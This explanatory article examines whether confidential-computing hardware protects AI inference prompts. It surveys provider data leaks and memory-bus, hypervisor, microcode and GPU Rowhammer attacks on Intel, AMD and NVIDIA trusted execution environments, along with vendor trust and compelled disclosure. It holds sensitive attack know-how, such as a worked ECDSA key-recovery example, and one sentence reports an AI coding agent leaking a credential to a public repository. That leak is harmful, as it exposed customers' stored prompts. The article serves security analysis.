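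Automatic scanning does not explain every case. Dragos sent one prompt containing a secret link, and 24 days later someone posted that link in a workplace chat, where people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

The test is good evidence that some providers failed to keep prompts private, but it cannot show that the others succeeded, because a company could store a prompt for years without opening the link or using the keys. It also does not measure how often real customers lose data. However, Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos believes the intruders almost certainly copied real requests too.

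OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, reacted within days. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model), some as a precaution. OpenRouter plans to run similar tests continuously.

### What attestation would have changed

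With attestation, a provider whose program never stores prompts cannot switch to one that does without changing the measurement. This is also true if a court orders the provider to start recording prompts, though the order could still force the provider to publish a new version or shut the service down.

This would have stopped the largest theft only if the user's software had encrypted each prompt for the TEE itself, leaving only ciphertext where requests first reached the provider. The stolen data included requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the copying took place at that point. A TEE around the model alone would not have protected prompts there.

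The same arrangement would have prevented the logging resellers from reading prompts, as long as they could not swap keys as in the Venice case. It would not automatically have stopped a monitoring system like MiniMax's, which could run inside the TEE as part of the approved program, but someone reading the source code could have found it.

Phala's customers were supposed to have this protection already. Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter removed, and that the breached server ran in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. The intruder had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not cover. Miller thinks proper use of the TEE should have stopped the theft. A client that checked the attestation and refused the developer mode would not have sent its prompt. Customers who go through an aggregator such as OpenRouter usually leave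 that check to others.

Two cases, Phala and NEAR AI, are too few to show whether TEE services suffer more or fewer breaches than ordinary ones. But Miller considers TEE providers overrepresented among the three providers that OpenRouter removed, because TEE providers together carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens.

Storing prompts creates a further target for attackers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes how an AI coding agent put one of Together AI's credentials in a public code repository. An outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July, then tested secrets found in them.

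Keeping no data is a disadvantage for companies that may later have to explain what their AI did. Robinson reports that on 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General sent federal prosecutors a memorandum telling them to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did, and that the memorandum mentions zero data retention (ZDR). The memorandum creates no new duty to keep records. The doctor's hospital could save its own copies of prompts and answers, but it would then have to protect them itself.

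## Attacks on the memory bus and through shared hardware

The intruders at NEAR AI and Phala reached customers' data without breaking the chips' protection, but researchers have broken that protection on both Intel and AMD servers. Some of their attacks need only control of the host's software, a threat that confidential computing promises to withstand, and the vendors usually patch the flaws. Others need brief physical access to the server's memory modules, and the vendors consider those attacks outside their responsibility.

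### Attacks from the hypervisor

CacheWarp, a 2024 attack, undid a confidential VM's recent memory writes. A processor keeps recent changes in its cache and copies them to main memory later. Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) explain that a faulty instruction on AMD chips let an attacker roll back the VM's state. Wang and Oswald write that the changed cache lines returned to their old contents on both SEV-ES and SEV-SNP. Suppose a login program stores 0 for "no error" and changes it to 1 when the password is wrong. If the hypervisor discards that change, the program reads 0 and lets the intruder in.

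The Heckler attack misuses interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause a program and run a short routine called a handler. The hypervisor legitimately sends interrupts, for instance when network data arrives. But some handlers change data that the paused program later uses, so a well-timed interrupt can alter the program's result. *Heckler* (2024) reports that this got past the password checks of two standard Linux programs, OpenSSH and sudo, on both SEV-SNP and TDX, which gave the hypervisor full control of the VM. On AMD, the researchers also falsified the output of statistics programs. A change to the Linux kernel blocked one type of interrupt on both platforms, but in March 2024 AMD systems still had no fix for the others.

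*TDXdown*, which Wilke and colleagues published the same year, describes an attack that only observes the virtual machine. The hypervisor single-steps a TDX virtual machine, interrupting it after every instruction or so, and counts how many instructions each stage of a calculation takes. Suppose an encryption program uses 10 instructions for each 0 in a secret key and 15 for each 1. Counts of 15, 10, 15 and 15 then reveal the bits 1011. Intel's next version of the TDX module stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time. *TDXploit*, by Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, showed in 2025 that a flaw in Intel's countermeasure made single-stepping possible again, and more reliable than before.

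Programmers can defend against instruction counting by writing code that takes the same steps whatever the secret is. Such code is common in encryption software but rare elsewhere. TDXRay, a later tool, traces which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, down to single cache lines. A program that turns the doctor's text into tokens looks up word fragments in a table, so a trace of its lookups could reveal some of the text. In its *TDXRay* notice, AMD classes all the techniques involved as known, documented and out of scope.

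### Mior and Skyfall

The most serious software attacks of 2026 affected AMD. Mior, which researchers at ETH Zurich made public in November, undermines the table in which SEV-SNP records who owns each page of memory. AMD's secure processor fills in this table when the server starts. *Mior* (2026) explains that the attacker changes the routing inside the chip so that the secure processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls. The secure processor reads its values back, finds them correct and finishes starting up, but part of the real table is still blank, including the entry that protects the table itself.

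The hypervisor can then rewrite the ownership rules. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers enabled debugging on a confidential VM configured to forbid it, then read and changed the VM's memory through AMD's debug commands. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, and the secure processor signed a report describing the harmless VM.

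Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, plus an add-in device. The researchers used a graphics card, and AI servers already contain GPUs. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop the attack despite these requirements, because AMD's threat model explicitly classes both the firmware and the hypervisor as untrusted. The team demonstrated the attack on one Zen 5 chip, the EPYC 9135, and considers the two previous generations potentially vulnerable. Turning on ciphertext hiding did not stop the attack.

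Two attacks before Mior, RMPocalypse (2025) and Fabricked (2026), corrupted the same table during start-up, and some researchers worked on all three. Mior exploits a separate flaw, so the fix for Fabricked did not prevent it. Three successful attacks suggest that AMD's start-up procedure has a weakness that individual patches have not removed.

Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data left in the processor's cache. When the hypervisor makes a VM fail to start, part of the VM's saved state is already in the cache, and the usual clean-up doesn't happen. The attacker can't read that data directly, but *SKYFALL* explains that the processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where in the cache to look. An attacker who picks an address with the same hash can make the processor briefly use the wrong data, then infer that data from timing.

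The team recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To get the key, they changed the VM's kernel so that it paused at the right moment, which makes this result weaker than Mior's. They say a real attacker could reach the same moment by single-stepping the VM.

Reviewers found most of the Intel flaws reported in 2026 before any public attack. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* (2026) reports that Google engineers spent five months of 2025 examining new TDX features with Intel. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has fixed, and 35 other weaknesses. In August, Intel (2026) released updates for further TDX module flaws, which it rated high severity.

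### How a patch shows up in attestation

A customer can't inspect the server, so a patch helps only if attestation can prove that the operator has installed it. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls its procedure for this TCB recovery. Intel adds the corrected components to the trusted computing base (TCB), operators install them, and customers use attestation to check that they have. AMD raises the version number of the corrected firmware or microcode, and the customer's software rejects any lower version.

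AMD's version-dependent signing key, which keeps old firmware from passing as new, relies on a chain of hashes. Each component has a version number v from 0 to 255, and in simplified form it receives the value

seed(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the chip's root secret

Firmware at version 4 gets the secret after 251 rounds of hashing, and firmware at version 3 gets it after 252. Version 4 can compute version 3's value with one more round. An attacker who takes over version 3 cannot sign a report as version 4, because nobody knows how to reverse the hash.

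SEV-SNP depends on a root secret stored in the processor's fuses, tiny switches that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In 2026, Shen and Qin extracted this secret from AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, the first with SEV-SNP. They used a weakness that AMD had disclosed briefly in 2021 to run their own code on the secure processor. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses but had not properly blocked writing to them. Setting a fuse to 1 changes the chip's signing key only if the fuse was 0, so the researchers could work out all 256 bits without reading any of them.

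The attack runs entirely in software. The chip's owner can then sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet, so a minimum-version rule gives no assurance for that chip. Most of the remedies that Shen and Qin propose require changes to the hardware or to code fixed in the chip at the factory. They demonstrated the attack only on third-generation processors, so a cautious customer can reject reports from those processors and accept reports from newer ones.

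Even an ordinary patch takes time to arrive. AMD lists its corrected firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall as dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, and they then have to pass it on. During these months, customers may get a vulnerable machine unless they insist on the fix, and insisting may leave them with few machines to use.

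### How TEE.fail extracted Intel's key

Patches cannot correct the way server processors encrypt memory. The same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an attacker with an interposer can see when a value repeats. In September 2025, researchers disclosed WireTap, an attack that uses this repetition against SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In under 45 minutes, it obtained a key that signs attestation reports, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A month later, several of the same researchers published TEE.fail, which also defeats TDX and works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

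TEE.fail mainly targeted Intel's provisioning certification key, which both SGX and TDX depend on. Each Intel server chip has a different one, which Intel certifies. An Intel enclave uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the attestation reports.

The enclave signs with ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature, it chooses a secret number k, uses it once and multiplies a public value by it. To save time, the program first fills a table with small multiples of the public value. It then works through k a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry for each group of bits. Chuang and colleagues outline the attack:

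1. While the program fills the table, the attacker records the ciphertexts. The public value is no secret, so the attacker can tell which ciphertext belongs to which entry.
2. The program fetches the entry for each group of bits in k. The attacker recognises its ciphertext and learns that group.
3. Once the attacker has all of k, the private key follows from the finished signature.

Suppose k has four bits and the program handles two at a time, so the table has entries 0 to 3. The attacker sees the ciphertext for entry 1 and then the one for entry 2. The groups are 01 and 10, so k is 0110, or 6.

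An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = (z + r × d) / k mod n

Here z comes from the message, n is a public prime and d is the private key. Only d and k are secret. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula:

d = (s × k − z) / r mod n

With n = 23, z = 4, r = 3, s = 8 and k = 6, the numerator, sk − z, is 44, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. Dividing 21 by 3 gives the private key, 7. One signature is enough because signing uses every bit of k.

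Chuang and colleagues did this on a machine with all of Intel's updates, which Intel's system rated "UpToDate", the best status available. Their equipment cost under $1,000 second-hand, but earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attack takes about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity*, but three according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The attacker must also control the operating system.

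The researchers used the key to sign a report full of meaningless measurements, and it passed at the "UpToDate" level. The key also works on other machines, so an attacker can break one server at home and use its key to present any computer as a genuine TDX machine or, with a borrowed GPU report, as a protected AI server.

AMD's newest chips, which use Zen 5, were vulnerable in a narrower way. The researchers extracted signing keys from encryption software inside a confidential VM, but did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack because it does not cover the memory bus.

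### From watching memory to changing it

TEE.fail can recover a secret only if the program handles it in a revealing way. An attacker who can restore old memory contents can do more, because they can influence what the protected program reads next.

Battering RAM did this on DDR4 in 2025 with a module that, according to KU Leuven, cost less than 50 euros. The module behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the firmware's check for two addresses that lead to the same memory. The Hacker News (2025) explains that it later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Because SGX enclaves share one encryption key, the researchers could copy a victim's ciphertext into their own enclave, which decrypted it. Keysight (2025) reports that on AMD, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate VM and put it back while a malicious VM was starting. The secure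 processor then attested the malicious VM as legitimate.

The DDR5 command format blocks this redirection, and Keysight wrote at the time that the weaknesses did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that the Battering RAM team expected a more advanced device to work on DDR5 because the underlying problem remained. TEE.fail and then DDRop confirmed this expectation.

DDRop, from September 2026, blocks selected writes to memory, so the old ciphertext stays in place and the processor decrypts it without detecting that it is stale. CacheWarp had the same effect, but DDRop acts on the memory bus, where a microcode update can't fix it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list $159 in parts for their device. It runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. Someone has to install the device once, and the rest of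 the attack runs in software.

On TDX, DDRop targets page tables, which tell the processor which physical memory belongs to a virtual machine (VM). Intel's TDX module fills a new page table with empty entries. If DDRop drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker had left in that memory. The attacker's VM can then reach any physical address in the server, including other customers' memory and the records that TDX keeps about each VM.

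One of those records controls whether the hypervisor may debug the VM. The victim's record is encrypted with a different key, so anything the attacker writes there decrypts to random bits. But a random bit permits debugging half the time, so the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is about 94%. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory in plain text and restores the original record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation stays valid.

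The attacker can also start a malicious VM and replace its measurement with that of a trusted program. TDX then signs a valid report for the false measurement. Intel's optional mode with authentication codes prevents the debugging attack but not this one, because an old memory line still matches its old code.

| Attack | Effect on memory traffic | Memory type | Protection broken | Main result | Cost of equipment |
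|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Redirects it | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Enclave data in plain text; false AMD measurement | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap (2025) | Observes it | DDR4 | SGX | Key for signing reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Observes it | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel certification key; program keys on AMD | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Drops writes | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | TDX memory in plain text; false TDX measurement | $159 in parts |

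All four attacks target the CPU's memory modules, which hold the doctor's prompt for a time even when the model runs on a GPU.

### Whether physical attacks count

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also called them out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. Both vendors' technical papers had excluded these attacks years earlier.

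Chuang and colleagues answer that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Blockchain services are the clearest case. Some of them let anyone with a validly attested server join from home, so an attacker with physical access to the hardware can be a regular participant. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, could extract secrets and profit by trading ahead of users. They also extracted the master key of Secret, a network that keeps contracts private.

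A large data centre is harder to attack. *Physical integrity* reports that Google's sites have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, and notes that fitting an interposer there would involve several people who might talk. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that a single brief visit is enough. They list rogue technicians, tampering with memory modules during delivery, and government-compelled access as possible routes.

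*Physical integrity* quotes a third view from Dionna Glaze, who worked on the firmware of Google's confidential VMs before moving to Apple. She thinks trying to remove the host from the trust boundary is a mistake, since no layer of security is perfect. In her view, confidential computing is meant to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data.

These attacks matter a great deal to a hospital that was promised that even its cloud company cannot read its records. They matter little if the hospital trusts the company and its prompts really go to that company's data center.

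### Proving where a machine is

TEE.fail shows that one stolen key threatens every customer whose software accepts any genuine Intel chip. The quickest remedy is to accept only chips on a list of machines in guarded buildings. A certification key belongs to one processor, so a forged report carries that processor's identity, and the customer's software can reject it if the processor is not on the list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing such lists or location checks.

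Somebody has to compile the list, though, and confirm that each chip is where it should be. Proof of Cloud gives this job to witnesses. They can cover a cloud company that issues no such evidence itself, but customers then have to trust the witnesses, and a chip could leave the building after they have recorded it. A research proposal with the same name, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), aims to give confidential VMs assurance that they run in a data centre.

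Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator vouch for its own machines. Each TDX report already contains an identifier for the processor, and the operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with that identifier. Resetting the processor to its factory state creates a new identifier and cancels the old statement, so an operator can recover after a key leaks. Smaller hosting companies could vouch for their machines in the same way as Google or Microsoft.

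According to *Physical integrity*, the scheme is voluntary, and the tools for it were not yet available in the first half of 2026. Google was working on something similar but had not said whether it would adopt Intel's version. Until an operator signs such statements, anyone with a TDX server can download the start-up firmware that Google publishes, run it at home, and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's Azure does sign evidence that a VM runs on its servers, but that evidence depends on Microsoft's own software inside the VM. *Physical integrity* comes from a writer who works for a company that builds on TEEs and has an interest in seeing these gaps closed.

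*TEE Anchor* extends endorsement by an organisation to several kinds of TEE. All these methods stop an attacker who compromises a machine elsewhere, but they don't stop a technician who fits DDRop to a listed, properly endorsed server, because that server still passes every check. The operator's signature also can't protect a customer from the operator, so these methods help a hospital only if it trusts its cloud company.

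### Memory encryption with freshness

Only a change in the memory encryption would help that second hospital. Version numbers and counters like those in client SGX would prevent the repeated ciphertexts that TEE.fail matches, and would let the processor detect the old data that Battering RAM and DDRop bring back.

*TEE Anchor* argues that waiting for this is unrealistic as of 2026 because it requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption in existing processors. They expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future and call for research into encryption that scales to large memories.

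Since a full counter tree adds too much overhead for a large server, a compromise might be to guarantee freshness only for page tables and the records about each VM, which occupy far less space. That should block the TDX attacks in which DDRop takes over a page table. It would not stop an attacker from replaying a program's own data or matching ciphertexts, so TEE.fail and simpler uses of DDRop would still work.

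### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer is an attack on memory that doesn't require touching the wires. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows, and rapidly reading one row many thousands of times can disturb the charges in nearby rows, flipping bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attacker can thus change data they have no permission to write.

GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack from the University of Toronto, flips bits in the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the researchers attacked four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Without error correction, they caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The same team's attack a year earlier caused 16 per gigabyte on the A6000.

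NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the defence. On these cards it repairs one flipped bit in a small block and detects two, but three flips can register as one, causing it to change the wrong bit. With correction switched on, a day of hammering one section of an A6000's memory caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until a reset. The team also used flipped bits to gain full control of the host computer.

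These results do not show that an H100 or B200 is vulnerable. All four cards use GDDR6 memory, while the H100 has stacked memory, which might be harder or easier to hammer. The researchers did not test stacked memory or confidential mode.

An attacker would also gain less from this attack against a confidential VM. The attacker must run a program on the same GPU, and in confidential mode that GPU belongs to one customer's VM, so other customers cannot run programs on it. Gaining control of the host is a serious compromise of an ordinary workstation, but confidential computing is designed for the case where the attacker already has that control.

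The remaining danger comes from code the customer runs. If a service let users run their own GPU programs inside one confidential VM, a vulnerable GPU would expose those users to one another. The H100 has no cryptographic check on its memory, so error correction is the main protection against a flipped bit in a model's weights. GPUThor shows that error correction can fail.

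## What it means to trust the hardware vendor

In all the attacks on memory and shared hardware, the attacker is an operator or a customer. The chip maker is assumed not to be hostile, because a TEE cannot protect data from the company that designed it. If the doctor's prompt runs on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, its protection depends on both companies being competent as well as honest. Trusting the vendor means accepting five separate claims, any one of which can be false while the other four are true.

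| Claim | What fails if it is false | Could a customer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The design has no serious flaw or back door | Anyone who knows the flaw may be able to read protected data or forge reports | Not from attestation, which can stay valid |
| The factory built the chip as designed | Altered circuits could leak data or keys | Hardly ever without examining the chip in a laboratory |
| Each chip's keys are secret | Whoever has a key can present an ordinary computer as that chip | Only if the chip's identity turns up somewhere it should not |
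| The chip runs only firmware that the vendor properly signed | Malicious firmware can switch off the isolation | Only if the report identifies the firmware and the customer has an independent record to compare |
| The certificate and revocation services answer truthfully | Customers accept fake or broken chips | Sometimes, by comparing answers with other customers |

The claim about manufacturing has the least public evidence for or against it. AMD and NVIDIA pay other companies to make their chips, so the claim covers those companies' factories too. None of the attacks described so far began with an altered chip. That may be because such tampering is rare, or because few people can look for it.

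Vendors have a worse record of keeping keys secret. Researchers have extracted Intel and AMD keys from servers. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 Mark Ermolov also announced that he had extracted a root SGX key from Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip. Nobody has shown the same attack on current servers, but the key protects secrets in the chip's fuses, which no update can change.

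Revocation has also failed without anyone being dishonest. SGX.Fail, a 2022 study listed in the same blog's timeline, found that vulnerable machines kept their "trusted" status for months after the flaws became public.

### A published key in AMD's signature check

Processors carry out complicated instructions with microcode, small internal programs that the vendor can update after the sale. AMD signs a hash of each update, and the processor checks the signature before loading the update. Anyone who can build a second update with the same hash can therefore reuse the original's signature.

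AMD calculated that hash with CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key. Google researchers found that this made the check unsafe. Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes their explanation. Leaving out a detail of the final step, CMAC works through the blocks of a message like this:

X_i = E_K(X_(i−1) xor M_i)

M_i is the next block, E_K is the AES cipher with key K, and X_i is a running value that starts at zero. The last running value is the hash. Someone who knows K can calculate every X_i and insert a block that gives an altered message the same hash as the original.

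In a toy version, the blocks are single digits, addition replaces xor, and the cipher multiplies by 7, adds 3 and keeps only the last digit. A genuine update with blocks 4 and 1 gives 1 after the first step and a hash of 7 after the second. An attacker who wants 9 as the first block gets 6 after the first step. The attacker then chooses 6 as the second block, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, just as 1 + 1 did in the genuine update. The hash is again 7, so AMD's signature is also valid for the attacker's update.

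Every Zen processor needs the same key to check updates, so extracting it from one chip exposes it for all of them. The researchers found the key in an old Zen 1 chip and recognised it as the example key in a public guide to CMAC from NIST, the US standards institute. AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. The researchers used it to forge updates and to forge public keys that the processor would accept as AMD's own.

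Their demonstration changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4, according to an earlier post on the same mailing list, Openwall (2025). The altered instruction also marked the value as invalid, so careful software would reject it. A real attacker could leave out that marking and make a confidential VM generate predictable keys.

AMD rated the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, high severity and confirmed that an attacker with administrator rights, which a cloud operator has, could break the secrecy and integrity of a VM protected by SEV-SNP. The affected processors go back to the first EPYC series of 2017, so the weakness existed for about seven years before Google reported it on 25 September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 3 February 2025.

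A hospital renting a confidential VM could not have noticed the problem during those years. The processor could not distinguish AMD's updates from forged ones, even though AMD's private signing key had not leaked and AMD had not signed anything improper. The fix replaced CMAC with a secure hash function, and customers can now check the attestation report to confirm that a machine has the fix.

Even then, the customer depends on the vendor to know which machines need the fix. AMD added its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list of affected products only on 7 April, two months after publication. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that a complete repair needs new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer, so an operating system update is not enough. Linux suppliers can't inspect these updates for their users either. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56161* reports "very limited to no visibility" into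 such files and says the company mostly passes them on.

### The dispute over the H20

AMD's flaw was a mistake, but in 2025 the Chinese government raised the possibility of a deliberate back door in NVIDIA's H20, a GPU designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April and lifted the block in July.

About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". Citing unnamed US experts, the regulator claimed that NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also mentioned that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA answered that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access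 or control them".

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hidden control would help attackers, because anyone who discovered it could use it too. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project that offered strong encryption but let the government recover the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the back door undermined users' confidence.

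Neither the regulator's statement nor NVIDIA's denial included evidence that an outsider could check. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that within two weeks Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work. The unproven suspicion may have reduced NVIDIA's sales, although Beijing could have had other reasons to discourage the purchases.

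The back door would break confidentiality only if it gave remote access to the GPU's memory or keys. Locating a GPU does not reveal the doctor's prompt. Disabling it remotely would stop the service, but TEEs do not guarantee availability. The regulator's published complaint was mainly about tracking and shutdown.

NVIDIA has since built location checks openly. The Decoder describes optional software that uses the GPU's confidential computing functions and estimates its location from how long messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers. According to Chinascope, NVIDIA said in December 2025 that the data flows only one way and that its servers cannot write to the chips. NVIDIA went further on 30 November 2026. It will require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence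 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. They must use the tool to prove where their GPUs are, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*.

A proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have reached forbidden destinations. The permitted methods include location signals and inspections. Congress was negotiating the bill in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The chip industry's association had called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

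None of this shows that the H20 contained a hidden function. Software that a customer knowingly installs is very different from a secret circuit. But NVIDIA's denial covers the chips as they are today. Because the company also signs their firmware, it could add a function in a later update, and the chips would accept it. The attestation report would show a new firmware version, but customers check whether a version is genuine against values that NVIDIA itself publishes.

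### Whether vendors keep copies of the keys

NVIDIA writes that software, firmware and the host never have access to the private key it burns into each GPU. Gu and colleagues add that, according to the company's patents, only one of the GPU's security processors can read the key. These statements describe what happens inside the chip, so they leave open whether the factory or NVIDIA keeps a copy outside it.

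*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the root keys of every CPU they ship, because they need the keys to certify the chips. The author calls this argument speculative. It does not hold for every design, since a chip could generate its own key pair and send the factory only the public key.

The evidence that the vendor keeps copies of chip secrets is firmer for Intel than for AMD. In 2016, Intel engineers described how the company kept a database of the root provisioning keys, from which SGX chips derive the keys they use to prove their identity. A second root key protects data that enclaves store on disk, and Intel said it tried to erase all traces of this key from the production line. For AMD, the copy is only inferred. Its chips derive a new signing key for every combination of firmware versions, and AMD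 has to certify each key, which is easiest if the company has a copy of the chip's secret.

A government with the vendor's root keys and the operator's help could impersonate a protected server. With a copy of a chip's identity key, the operator could set up an unprotected server, sign a false report for it and wait for the doctor's software to send the prompt. A root key would not decrypt a recording of the doctor's session, because the processor encrypts memory with new random keys that it generates for each start or each VM. *Physical integrity* therefore overstates what the root keys can do when it concludes that such a government would hold both the encrypted data and the key to it.

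The vendor could do this even without copies of chips' keys, because it runs the certificate authority and could certify a new key for a chip that does not exist. A customer who accepts only listed machines would reject the unfamiliar identity, but might accept a copied key because it belongs to a chip that may be on the list. Retained keys therefore add the most risk for customers who check machines against a list.

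### Compelled disclosure

A government may be able to order a vendor to cooperate instead of exploiting a flaw. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. *Physical integrity* suggests that such a letter could force a CPU vendor to hand over signing keys, but this is doubtful because the letters cover records such as subscriber and billing details. Obtaining keys or altered firmware would probably require a court order or some other legal power. Still, every vendor is subject to some government, and a customer can't know what that government has ordered in secret.

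An operator acting alone can hand over encrypted files, record network traffic, tamper with the start-up firmware or let an investigator attach an interposer, while a vendor acting alone has none of the customer's data. A government that can compel both can get a fake server with valid certificates. SC Media reports that researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, question whether confidential computing can deliver "digital sovereignty" while customers still have to trust the manufacturer. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American companies, which helps explain these doubts, and moving the servers to Germany would not change who certifies the chips.

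Dionna Glaze argues that the technology makes compelled disclosure too expensive rather than impossible, and this evidence fits that view fairly well. If an operator is compelled to disclose data on an ordinary server, it needs one administrator to copy the memory. With a confidential VM, it needs an unpatched flaw, equipment on the memory bus or help from the vendor. Each of these routes involves more people, and some leave evidence that a customer could find. Glaze also argues that an operator would not take the risk, because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

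This argument has two weaknesses. Much of the expense is a one-time cost, so an operator that has already built a working method can answer the next order cheaply. *Physical integrity* concedes that the threat of a whistleblower depends on where the operator is. That threat is much weaker in a country where employees cannot safely speak, or where customers have no other supplier.

### When the operator supplies the root of trust

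The discussion so far has assumed that the operator and the hardware vendor are separate companies. That separation is much of the reason for trusting a TEE, since the vendor cannot see the data and the operator cannot sign attestations for the chip. Several large cloud providers weaken or remove this separation.

| Arrangement | Who vouches for the machine | What the customer must accept from the operator |
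|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud confidential VM | Intel or AMD | Start-up firmware |
| Azure confidential VM | Intel or AMD, and Microsoft | A software layer inside the VM |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | Hardware, hypervisor and signature |
| Apple's service on Apple chips | Apple | Chips, software and servers |
| Google's service on TPUs | Google, with AMD for some servers | TPUs and the system that approves servers |

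AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines without storage or a network connection of their own. Unmitigated Risk praises them as a system designed for the cloud from the start, with a small hypervisor and dedicated resources that avoid many side channels. *Physical integrity* says Nitro is "not a TEE", because it lacks memory encryption and the kind of isolation that Intel and AMD build into their processors. These judgements are compatible, because Nitro can protect a hospital's records from the hospital's own administrators and from other customers, but not from AWS, which designs the system, runs it and signs the report. In return, the hospital has only one signed document and one chain of certificates to check.

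Apple has the same concentration of power over its own servers, and Google has it over the TPU, so a secret order to either company could give access to the hardware, the keys and the data. Apple's public log of software does make some kinds of cheating visible.

On Google Cloud's ordinary confidential VMs, Intel or AMD signs the report, but Google supplies the first code that runs inside the VM. *Physical integrity* explains that Google publishes this firmware and signs its measurements but doesn't publish the source code, and outsiders cannot reproduce the build. A customer can confirm that the VM started with Google's firmware but has to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. Google's host also supplies the ACPI tables, without signed reference values. These tables can contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs with access to all of the VM's memory. The BadAML attack used such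 programs to access private memory, and researchers at Edgeless Systems reproduced it on SEV-SNP. Google's customers therefore depend on their operator's good faith, as Microsoft's and Amazon's customers do.

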